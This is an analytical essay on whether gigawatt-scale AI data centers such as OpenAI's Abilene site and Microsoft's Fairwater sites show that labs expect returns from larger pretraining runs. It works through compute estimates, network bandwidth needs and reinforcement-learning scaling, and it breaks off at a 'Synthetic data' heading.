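# Gigawatt-scale AI clusters as evidence of belief in pretraining returns

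## What a gigawatt cluster can do, and why GPT-4.5 raised the question

A gigawatt-scale AI cluster is a data center, or a group of neighboring ones, that draws about a billion watts of electricity to run AI chips. Seattle uses about as much on average, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of models and data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. In 2025 and 2026, the AI developers OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Anthropic committed with their partners to several sites of this size, each costing tens of billions of dollars.

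The rush to build gigawatt clusters came soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the largest model OpenAI had made, and many people concluded from its modest gains that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. The new clusters may still reflect confidence in pretraining, since they seem made for it. But a lab can use a million chips in several ways, and most of them don't require a larger pretraining run.

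### Five uses for the same chips

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of training. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and the result is a base model. All the chips work in sync on this one model for weeks or months.

Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as coding or mathematics problems, and the lab updates it according to how well it did. Generating an attempt, called a rollout, is the same kind of computation as answering a user's question, so much of the chip time in RL goes to producing text.

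Synthetic data is text or solutions that a lab generates with one model and uses to train another. OpenAI did something similar for GPT-4.5. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes new techniques for training large models on data derived from smaller ones.

Researchers run experiments to test which methods work before they commit to a long run. Failed runs and models that are never released count as experiments too. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including experiments, data generation and training. Only about $500 million of that went to final training runs, which produced the released models.

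Inference means running a trained model to produce output, for customers or for the lab's own staff. Customers expect answers at once, so inference competes every day with all other uses of the lab's computing capacity. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that most paying users had to wait a week for the model because, according to chief executive Sam Altman, OpenAI lacked the computing capacity.

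### From megawatts to a training run

The site OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, shows how much pretraining a cluster of this size could support. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on November 1, 2026, puts it at 824 megawatts of IT power, the electricity used by computing equipment alone, and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add about 40% at peak, by Epoch AI's general estimate, which brings the whole facility to about 1.15 gigawatts. Processors, memory and networking gear also draw power, so only about 41% of the power entering such a facility at peak reaches the AI chips.

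Data centers hold different chips, so Epoch AI adds up their peak speeds and divides by the speed of one Nvidia H100, an older chip. Abilene, with its newer Nvidia B200s and B300s, comes to about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. This unit doesn't measure power use. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, so 824 megawatts would run only about 650,000 actual H100s.

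Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines the H100-equivalent by the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, 1.979e15 operations per second (the notation means 1.979 times 10 to the 15th power). On 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, the chip reaches half that, 9.89e14. Epoch AI believes that most leading labs now train on 8-bit numbers. The estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, rest on 16-bit speeds, however, so the lower figure gives the fairer comparison. The sum is then simple:

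training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, roughly the time that GPT-4 took. At 30% utilization:

1.02e6 × 9.89e14 × 0.30 × 7.8e6 ≈ 2.4e27 FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1e25 FLOP, so Abilene could do a training run about 110 times as large.

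| Utilization | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.2e27 | about 55 |
| 30% | 2.4e27 | about 110 |
| 35% | 2.7e27 | about 130 |
| 50% | 3.9e27 | about 185 |

Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining, but they were studying Chinese labs using the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and slower links between chips. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% for large training runs in general, so Abilene may belong in the upper half of the table. Ninety uninterrupted days is a generous assumption, though, because idle time and maintenance hold average power use to 60% to 80% of capacity across the sites that Epoch AI follows.

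GPT-4's figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI classes it as speculative because it rests on second-hand reports of 25,000 older chips running for about three months. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow reached about 2e25 both from those reports and from leaked figures for the model's size and training data. The agreement makes the figure somewhat more credible, though both estimates rely on leaks.

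Epoch AI has written that Abilene will have more than 250 times the computing power of GPT-4's cluster, but that figure compares Abilene's 8-bit speed with the 16-bit speed of GPT-4's cluster. With 16-bit speeds for both, the ratio is about 130. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, used 16-bit speeds throughout and found that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month in December 2025. The comparable figure for Abilene, by the calculation above, is about 37.

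All of this assumes that the whole site works on one pretraining run. If OpenAI used it for RL for the same 90 days, the total would be lower, because utilization in RL is only 5% to 20% by Denain and Wu's estimate (1% to 10% in their appendix). Even the higher range gives only 4e26 to 1.6e27 FLOP, though the chips would be just as busy and cost just as much. A small FLOP count for a finished model is therefore poor evidence that the lab left its chips idle.

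### GPT-4.5 and the verdict on pretraining

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, as a "research preview". The company presented it as the next step after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had improved mainly through more pretraining. It distinguished these models from its reasoning models, such as o1 and o3-mini, which it had trained with RL to work through a problem in steps before answering.

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had early access to GPT-4.5, said that it had received ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute (quoted in Willison 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which at 30% utilization works out to between 4 and 20 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI has also published a much lower figure, 6.4e25 FLOP or about three times GPT-4's compute, but it inferred that figure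 from test scores. This method underestimates the compute of any model that scores poorly for its size, and whether GPT-4.5 did so is disputed.

Despite all that compute, GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model, but not dramatically better. It correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on a test of factual knowledge, against GPT-4o's 38.2%, and human testers preferred its replies 57% to 63% of the time. On tasks that require step-by-step reasoning, it did much worse than o3-mini, a far cheaper model. It scored 36.7% against 87.3% on a mathematics competition and 38% against 61% on a standard coding test. Developers paid 30 times GPT-4o's price for text they sent to the model and 15 times for text it produced. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally meant the model to be GPT-5. Within a month and a half of the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw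 the model.

People drew two different conclusions from this and often conflated them. One was that pretraining had stopped working. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, wrote that scaling had hit the wall he had predicted. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) cited enormous costs, diminishing returns and a dwindling supply of good data. TechTalks' *Was GPT-4.5 a failure?* (2025) tied the result to a December 2024 talk by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who said that pretraining as people knew it would end because "there's only one internet". If data is the limit, adding chips does not help pretraining, though a gigawatt site may have other uses.

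The other conclusion was that pretraining still worked as before but had become poor value for money. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, told Kantrowitz, who hosts the Big Technology podcast, that the model had performed as the company predicted, though Chen had an interest in defending it. The blogger tmychow tested the claim from outside OpenAI by fitting a trend to Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5 fell on or above that trend. The test is rough because it applies a trend from one company's models to another company's model, and differences in later training make the comparison less reliable.

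Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, had less reason to flatter the company after leaving it. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he agreed that pretraining had reached diminishing returns and added that they are inherent. A model's intelligence rises with the logarithm of its training compute, so each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4's compute, the whole Abilene, Texas, site running for 90 days would supply about eleven times GPT-4.5's. That would be one more step of the kind that disappointed people in 2025, before counting any gain from better methods. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, a typical rental price in 2024, the run would cost about $4.4 billion.

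Reasoning models offered the same improvement for far less money. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that the new RL techniques let a lab cut pretraining about tenfold and still match the old performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on reasoning training matches spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older post-training. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 is decent evidence that pretraining was the worse investment in 2025, but weak evidence that it had stopped working.

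### What a building can show about a belief

The clusters seem to settle a question that GPT-4.5 could not, which is whether labs still expect larger pretraining runs to be worth the money. On the face of it, a lab that pays for a site able to hold 110 GPT-4s must expect this. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to infer what consumers want from what they buy. The approach appeals here because AI executives have good reason to sound confident whether or not they are, and spending tens of billions of dollars is harder to fake.

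McGrew's account of how labs work strengthens the inference. McGrew said a pretraining run takes up the whole data center for months, and the next, larger run has to wait for a new data center, which takes years. Reasoning was improving every six months without that wait. On this view, a lab builds a bigger site when it wants to do a larger pretraining run.

Scarce chips could also explain the pause. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have occupied around half of them for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" for a company with customers to serve.

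Still, a lab may want a gigawatt site for other work, so building one doesn't necessarily show that the lab believes in pretraining returns. Even a 90-day pretraining run on every chip leaves nine months of the year free, and at some labs the growth of inference and experiments might fill the site without any pretraining. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and a company growing its compute spending that fast needs more chips for nearly everything it does.

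The commitment may also be an option that the lab can drop or resell. A site takes around two years to build, so a lab that is unsure whether pretraining will be worthwhile in 2027 has to order in 2025. A modest chance of needing the site may be reason enough, particularly if the lab can use the chips for inference instead. Companies do scale back their plans. Construction of the second phase of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin paused in January 2025, and the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight site in Texas from seven planned buildings to as few as three or four. Stopping early also costs less than the full price of a site. Of the $38 billion that Epoch AI allows for each gigawatt of IT power, $26 billion goes to servers and networks, which a builder need not install until the halls are ready. Owners can also rent out finished capacity. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents some of its data center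 capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Oracle, a cloud company, owns the chips in Abilene and rents them to OpenAI. It gets paid whether OpenAI uses them to pretrain a giant model or to answer users' questions, so its spending shows only that it expects OpenAI to want the capacity and be able to pay for it. Evidence of OpenAI's own beliefs has to come from what OpenAI promised in return.

Four kinds of evidence can help tell these readings apart, and one is network design. Pretraining needs a coherent cluster, meaning chips joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one run in step, while separate groups of chips can serve customers. A lab that pays to join a whole site together is therefore buying something that inference does not require. The lack of such a network is weaker evidence, because OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster, as its chief system architect,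 Amin Tootoonchian, explains in a passage quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

Contract terms show how much of its commitment a lab can back out of, including how long it must pay, whether it can cancel or sublet, and who takes the loss if it does. The most direct evidence is what the lab then ran on the site, but this is often the hardest to get because outsiders frequently do not know who is using a finished data center, let alone for what.

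How a lab divides its compute also matters. If final training runs take only a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, pretraining is plainly not the chips' main use. But if the lab's total compute grows tenfold and that share stays the same, its final runs can still grow tenfold.

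## How network design shows intended use, with Microsoft's Fairwater sites as the example

Network design is the easiest of these clues to find because builders readily discuss it, often years before anyone trains a model on the site. Microsoft has said more about its networks than most. A dedicated long-distance link connects its two operating Fairwater data centers, one in Wisconsin and one near Atlanta, Georgia. Whether that link suggests pretraining depends on what pretraining needs from a network that other uses don't.

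### Why pretraining runs in lockstep

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which pretraining adjusts in many small steps. At each step, the chips hold identical copies of the model and divide a batch of text among them. Each copy tries to predict its share of the text and produces a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would have improved the prediction. The chips then average the gradients and apply the same change to every copy. No chip starts the next step until the averaging finishes.

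The wait keeps the copies identical, which makes training stable, but it also slows every chip to the speed of the slowest. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, point out that one chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slow. They describe a run at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which utilization fell from 40% to 30% as more and more chips slowed down, until engineers removed the slow ones and restarted. On a million chips, that drop would waste as much capacity as leaving 250,000 idle.

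Failures waste even more time, because the run normally has to go back to its last saved state. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or one failure about every 26 seconds. A conventional run spent only 27% of its time on useful work, or 58% if it could carry on with the surviving chips. The Google team deliberately chose a harsh failure rate, so real runs should do better. A slow network delays a run much as a slow chip does, because every chip waits for the gradients to arrive.

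Serving customers requires far less networking than training does. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy spreads over many chips, which need very fast links to exchange partial results constantly. But the group can be as small as one rack, which can answer a user without exchanging data with other racks. *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, Microsoft's announcement of the Wisconsin site, describes racks of 72 Nvidia chips that share 14 terabytes of memory and work as "a single, giant accelerator".

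Rollouts in RL work the same way. Thousands of racks can run different tasks at once, communicating with the rest of the system only to send results and receive the updated model. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes rollouts and synthetic data as easier to split up than pretraining. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, likewise write that post-training doesn't need large amounts of compute in one place. A network that connects a hundred thousand chips goes well beyond what either use requires.

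### How much data two sites must exchange

A run can span two sites if they average their gradients fast enough. The speed they need depends on the size of the model and the length of a step:

bandwidth = parameters × bits per number ÷ seconds per step

Suppose a lab trains a model with 80 trillion parameters on about two gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin chips, a plausible project for 2028. The gradient has one number for each parameter. At 8 bits, or one byte, per number, each site must send the other 80 terabytes at every step. With a batch of about 300 million tokens (the word fragments that models read) and 30% utilization, a step takes about 2.7 seconds:

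80e12 × 8 ÷ 2.7 ≈ 2.4e14 bits per second, or 240 terabits per second

A pair of optical fibers, one for each direction, carries roughly 30 to 70 terabits per second, so this takes four to eight pairs, and a standard cable holds 144.

That bandwidth is the minimum because it lets the exchange take as long as the computing. If the chips sat idle during the exchange, the run would take twice as long. They can overlap some of this work, for example by sending the gradients of some layers while still computing others. Epoch AI plans for the worst case, with no overlap, and allows the exchange only 5% of the computing time. This multiplies the required bandwidth by 20. Averaging also works better with more precise numbers, which take more bits.

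| Bits per number | Data sent per step | Bandwidth if the exchange may fill the step | Fiber pairs for that | Bandwidth if it may take 5% of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 TB | 240 Tb/s | 4 to 8 | 4,700 Tb/s |
| 16 | 160 TB | 470 Tb/s | 7 to 16 | 9,500 Tb/s |
| 32 | 320 TB | 950 Tb/s | 14 to 32 | 19,000 Tb/s |

Adding sites can increase the traffic leaving each one. If four sites each send their whole gradient to the other three, each sends three times as much data as it would with only two sites. Arranging the sites in a ring avoids most of this increase. Each site passes partial sums to its neighbors, and every link carries about one model's worth of data per step in each direction, however many sites there are. Epoch AI worked through such a ring with 23 sites, 4,800 kilometers of fiber and ten gigawatts of power. It calculated that training a 72-trillion-parameter model with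 16-bit gradients would need links of 6,000 terabits per second, or about 120 fiber pairs.

The distance between sites matters little for exchanging gradients. Epoch AI calculates that light needs 24 milliseconds to go around its whole ring of sites, while a training step takes nearly five seconds. This is more convincing here than the view of Patel and colleagues, who put the round trip between the American coasts at 43 milliseconds and thought this would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronized training. Delay does matter for the partial results that chips exchange many times within a step, but Epoch AI's plan keeps that traffic inside each site.

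A lab can also cut the bandwidth by exchanging gradients less often, most simply by using a larger batch so that the chips compute for longer between exchanges. In the example, tripling the batch to 900 million tokens would cut the bandwidth from 240 terabits per second to 80. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, though, extra text barely improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments that this point is around 1.1 billion tokens for a training set of 2,000 trillion tokens. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used batches of at most 63 million tokens for its V3 model, so batches this large are still an extrapolation.

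### Training with less communication

In DiLoCo, a more radical method from Google DeepMind, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a number of steps. The changes from all the sites are then combined and applied to every copy. With 24 steps between exchanges, the average traffic in the example above would fall from 240 to 10 terabits per second.

Sites using DiLoCo still had to wait for each other at every exchange. Douillard and colleagues removed that wait in 2026. Their version divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one at each step, which spreads the traffic evenly. A central program merges the updates it has received without waiting for slower sites, which catch up later. In the simulation with 1.2 million chips, a run divided into eight independent groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for the better conventional method. It scored about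 as well on tests of text and image understanding.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a Google DeepMind post, describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions on links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. The team estimated that, across eight data centers, its method needs 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

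A model with 12 billion parameters is tiny for a gigawatt cluster, however. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) noted that earlier work had also stopped at around 10 billion, and that few researchers had checked how such models perform after fine-tuning. Douillard and colleagues have since reported that the method doesn't harm later training, and that it compares better with conventional training as models grow. But *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes the original method's exchanges as heavy on bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow machines. Nobody has published a test with trillions of parameters. A lab about to spend billions of dollars on one run would probably still want the fast link, though in a few years it may not need one.

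### The Fairwater sites

Microsoft built each Fairwater site as one coherent cluster. Within a rack, the 72 chips exchange data at 1.8 terabytes per second. Beyond the rack, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), each chip has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to a network that can join hundreds of thousands of chips. Microsoft put the chips on two floors to shorten the cables. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a building holds over 150,000 chips, so its chips' connections to this network can carry about 120,000 terabits per second in total.

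The link between the sites, which Microsoft calls the AI WAN (wide area network), has much less bandwidth. It spans roughly 700 miles, according to GeekWire. Microsoft hasn't published its speed, but Ontiveros and colleagues put the planned capacity at over 300 terabits per second, with room to grow beyond 10,000. The lower figure is about a 400th of what one building's network can carry, but it would be enough for many models. At that speed, the 16-bit gradient of a model with 2 trillion parameters would cross in about a tenth of a second. Exchanging 8-bit gradients for the 80-trillion-parameter model would take more than two seconds, nearly the whole step. At 10,000 terabits per second, even that model's 16-bit gradients would fit into 5% of the step.

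Microsoft presented the network linking its Fairwater sites as a way to train very large models. Its article *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, published when the Atlanta site opened in late 2025, quotes Azure manager Alistair Speirs describing "a network of sites supporting that one job". In the same article, Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, said that training now takes several data centers. Microsoft said it built them so far apart because land and power are scarce. It also claimed that the network could support models with hundreds of trillions of parameters.

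The same article lists RL, fine-tuning, evaluation and synthetic data as part of training, and says the sites can also serve customers. In the interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Microsoft's chief executive whether the links were a big bet on a huge model that would take two regions to train. Nadella answered that the goal was to combine the sites for a large training job, but that Microsoft would then use them for data generation and inference too. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, told Patel that the Atlanta building offered ten times the capacity used to train GPT-5. This is a smaller increase than it sounds, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

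The two sites have grown at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that Atlanta had 388,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and reached its current 769,000, with 636 megawatts of IT power, in June 2026. Wisconsin started up in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that it has 446,000 H100-equivalents and 369 megawatts so far. When Microsoft (2026) announced that the first building was complete, it called Wisconsin home to the world's most powerful supercomputer. Epoch AI's figures don't support this, at least for whole sites, because Atlanta has more computing capacity.

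The Wisconsin site is expected to become the larger one. Epoch AI projects that it will have 4.5 million H100-equivalents and 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, at a cost of $85.7 billion. Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity*, updated in November 2026, lists no site with a larger planned size. The schedule looks optimistic. Epoch AI expects the second building to open in February 2027, whereas Microsoft gives 2028 for its second facility. In December 2025, Lee expected the site to handle over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, but on Epoch AI's newer timeline it will have only about a fifth of its planned chips by then. Microsoft also keeps changing the design. Epoch AI's projection assumes nine more buildings after the first two, but in October 2026 village planners backed a revision with fewer buildings and a larger footprint of more than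 5.8 million square feet (Casey, 2026, *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*).

Much less is known about what has run on the chips. Ontiveros and colleagues describe the Wisconsin facility as dedicated entirely to OpenAI, and Epoch AI lists OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users of both sites. SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, expected xAI and the French lab Mistral to use the Atlanta site as well. Microsoft named no model when it announced that the Wisconsin building was complete. The public evidence therefore concerns what Fairwater makes possible, and a run spanning both sites remains a stated intention.

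### What a fast network proves

The link between the Fairwater sites points specifically to pretraining, since neither inference nor rollouts need hundreds of terabits per second between states. But the link was probably cheap relative to the sites, so it could be worth building just to keep the option of a giant run. Epoch AI put the network for its ring of 23 sites at $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers, not counting about $150 billion of Nvidia racks. At the same prices, 700 miles of fiber with the same capacity, plus switches at both ends, would cost about $80 million. Epoch AI estimates that the two Fairwater sites have cost $38 billion so far, so even a link five times as expensive would add only about 1%.

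The link also doesn't enlarge a run by much. At 30% utilization for 90 days, as assumed for Abilene, Atlanta alone could do a pretraining run of about 1.8e27 FLOP. Adding Wisconsin raises this to 2.8e27, an increase of 58%. If gains follow the logarithm of compute, as McGrew said, this would give about a fifth of the gain from a tenfold increase. Once Wisconsin reaches its planned size, adding Atlanta would enlarge a Wisconsin run by only 17%. The link could matter more if Microsoft connects more sites, as it says it will.

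The network inside each building is a costlier commitment. Nadella said that the Atlanta building has about five million network connections, and Guthrie compared its optical parts with those in all of Microsoft's cloud data centers two and a half years earlier. An owner who expected only to serve chatbots could have done without much of this network. But large RL runs also use such networks, because the chips that update the model work in step, as they do in pretraining. Epoch AI adds that a tightly connected cluster can run any training method that a loosely connected one can, while the reverse isn't true. The better network therefore protects the owner if methods change, which is a reason to build it even without a particular run in mind.

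Google has also linked its sites for years. According to Patel and colleagues, it trained Gemini 1 Ultra, its largest model of 2023, across several data centers, and it was adding high-speed fiber between campuses 15 to 50 miles apart in Iowa and Nebraska. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart in May 2025. If a lab routinely links its sites, the links are weak evidence that its expectations for pretraining have changed.

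Fairwater's dates weaken the inference further. Land clearing began near Atlanta in April 2023 and in Wisconsin that July. Patel and colleagues described OpenAI and Microsoft's plan to link giant campuses in September 2024, five months before GPT-4.5 was released. The design is good evidence that in 2023 and 2024 the two companies expected larger pretraining runs, but much weaker evidence that they still did after February 2025, when finishing what they had started was the cheap option.

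A site-wide network probably means that the builder wanted the whole site to be able to work on one job, and thought such a job likely enough to justify the network's cost. It doesn't show whether a lab has scheduled a pretraining run or only wants the option. Like Oracle in Abilene, Microsoft was building for a tenant, so it may have been following OpenAI's wishes, or making sure that others would want the building if OpenAI left.

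Without a fast link between its sites or buildings, a lab can still do a very large training run in one of them. The first Wisconsin building alone could do about 1e27 FLOP in 90 days, roughly 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and, by Karpathy's figure, five times that used for GPT-4.5. xAI has separate buildings for training and inference and has had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its newer site, but this doesn't rule out big pretraining runs there. Abilene's single network also doesn't guarantee that such runs will happen at that site. The owner can also add fiber between buildings later at modest cost.

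The lack of a fast network inside the building would be much stronger evidence. If only ordinary connections linked the racks, conventional pretraining on all the chips would be impractical, and adding a fast network later would mean rewiring tens of thousands of chips in halls laid out without regard to cable length. A lab that ordered such a building almost certainly didn't intend to pretrain a frontier model there, though it might still plan to do so elsewhere.

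## Reinforcement learning and synthetic data as uses for a large cluster

RL puts far less strain on a network than pretraining does but can still use an enormous number of chips. A lab that had given up on larger pretraining runs might therefore still want a gigawatt site, if it had enough RL tasks and expected good returns from training on them.

### One step of RL

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* describes the training loop for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The model writes many answers to each question in a batch. A program scores them, for instance by running tests on code or checking the result of a math problem, and sometimes another language model does the grading. The system then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers that scored above the average for their question more likely and those below it less likely. The updated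 model then starts on the next batch.

Training coding agents with RL takes more infrastructure. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the setup at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Each rollout is a long session where the model reads files, runs commands and edits code inside its own virtual machine. Cursor ran the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe, separate from the chips that updated the model. After each update, the training cluster uploaded the changes to ordinary cloud storage, and the other clusters downloaded them, sometimes switching to the new version in the middle of a rollout. The model has about a trillion parameters, but RL changes them so little at each step that the upload was only a few gigabytes. Pretraining a model of that size across two sites would require exchanging about a terabyte at every step.

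Most of the chip time goes to generating the rollouts. The model generates one token at a time, and the chips must read the parameters from memory again for each one, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. During the update, the whole text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens together. Epoch AI counts 4 FLOP per active parameter to generate each of R1's tokens and another 4 to train on it. (Active parameters are those used for a given token, 37 billion of R1's 671 billion.) If the chips reached 5% of their peak speed during generation and 25% during the update, generation would take five-sixths of the time. R1's design requires unusually many FLOP for generation. At the same speeds, a more conventional model that needs 2 FLOP for generation and 6 for the update would spend about 60% of the time on generation.

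This is why RL can require more chips than pretraining for the same number of FLOP. A job of 1e27 FLOP that has to finish in 90 days needs about 520,000 H100s at 25% utilization, the middle of Denain and Wu's 15% to 35% range for pretraining. At 12.5%, the middle of their 5% to 20% range for RL, it needs just over a million, or all of Abilene, and at 5% it needs 2.6 million. Both ranges are assumptions rather than measurements, and they overlap, so a very well-run RL job could achieve higher utilization than a badly run pretraining job.

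### From tasks to FLOP

The arithmetic in an RL run is a chain of multiplications:

RL compute = steps × tasks per step × rollouts per task × tokens per rollout × active parameters × FLOP per parameter per token

Epoch AI has applied this to R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained while developing R1, and, in *How far can reasoning models scale*, to Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-reasoning.

| | Phi-4-reasoning | R1-Zero |
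|---|---|---|
| Steps | 90 | 8,000 |
| Tasks per step | 64 | 1,024 (assumed) |
| Rollouts per task | 8 | 64 (assumed) |
| Tokens per rollout | 10,000 (assumed) | 4,000 |
| Total tokens | 460 million | 2.1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 14 billion | 37 billion |
| FLOP per parameter per token | 6 | 8 |
| RL compute | 4e19 FLOP | 6e23 FLOP |
| Share of pretraining compute | under 0.01% | about 20% |

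DeepSeek pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that took 3.3e24 FLOP, about five times the estimate for RL.

Epoch AI's RL figure is almost certainly too high. Epoch took the number of tasks and rollouts from earlier DeepSeek work and warned that they were the weakest part of its estimate. *DeepSeek R1*, an online summary of the model's training, gives the chip time for R1-Zero as 101,000 hours on H800s. Even if the chips ran constantly at full 8-bit speed, those hours would yield only 5.5e23 FLOP. At 5% to 20% utilization they yield 3e22 to 1.1e23 FLOP, or roughly 1% to 3% of pretraining. RL used about 4% as much chip time as pretraining, which took 2.66 million hours.

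Filling a gigawatt site takes a much bigger job. Suppose a lab ran RL on all of Abilene for 90 days at 10% utilization, using a model with 200 billion active parameters. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, the site could generate and train on about 490 trillion tokens. That is 4.9 billion rollouts of 100,000 tokens each, a plausible length for coding agents. At 32 rollouts per task, the lab would need about 150 million tasks. It could reuse some of them, though Cursor never trains on the same task twice.

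Time is another limit. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of 100,000 tokens takes over half an hour, however many chips the lab owns. If each step waited for the previous one, 90 days would allow about 3,900 steps. Labs can overlap steps, as Cursor does, but extra chips mostly add rollouts to each step, and the benefit of more rollouts levels off. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of rollouts stops growing at a point that depends on the model, the size of the dataset and the difficulty of the problems. So RL can fill a gigawatt site, but only if the lab has a vast supply of good tasks.

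### Grok 4 and Composer 1.5

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that every lab was still spending little on RL. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, he said that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working quickly toward "hundreds of millions and billions". At $2 per H100-hour, a billion dollars would pay for about 20 days on the Abilene cluster. So at least one lab leader already expected RL to need very large clusters a month before GPT-4.5's disappointing release.

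xAI said that it had reached this scale six months later. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute it had used before. It also said that it had made training six times as compute-efficient and had extended its checkable tasks from mathematics and coding to many more fields. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the comparison as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. A chart at the launch showed RL compute about level with pretraining compute.

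According to R&D World, xAI founder Elon Musk said at the Grok 4 launch that training had grown by an order of magnitude since Grok 3. If Grok 3's RL used a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, and Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining and ten times the RL, total training compute rose only from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining compute. The tenfold figure therefore probably describes RL alone. Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder, said that Grok 4 had ten times more RL compute than any rival, but rivals publish too little for anyone to check.

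Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million to train, though it warns that xAI's statements are vague. If RL took half of those hours, it would have kept 200,000 H100s busy for 26 days, and Abilene could do the same work in five days.

Cursor went further with Composer 1.5, a coding model it released in February 2026. Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a marketing firm's guide to the model, reports that Cursor scaled up RL by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model as Composer 1, and that this later training used more compute than pretraining did. Cursor's launch post, *Introducing Composer 1.5*, gives no compute figures. The later training may still have used few chips, because pretraining a small model takes little compute.

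*An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes RL infrastructure that gave Cognition, a coding company, a hundred times more compute for a new model built on an unchanged base. Cursor says that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL. That share includes more pretraining on code, so RL used less than 85%. Cursor also started from Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese lab Moonshot had already pretrained.

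### Synthetic data

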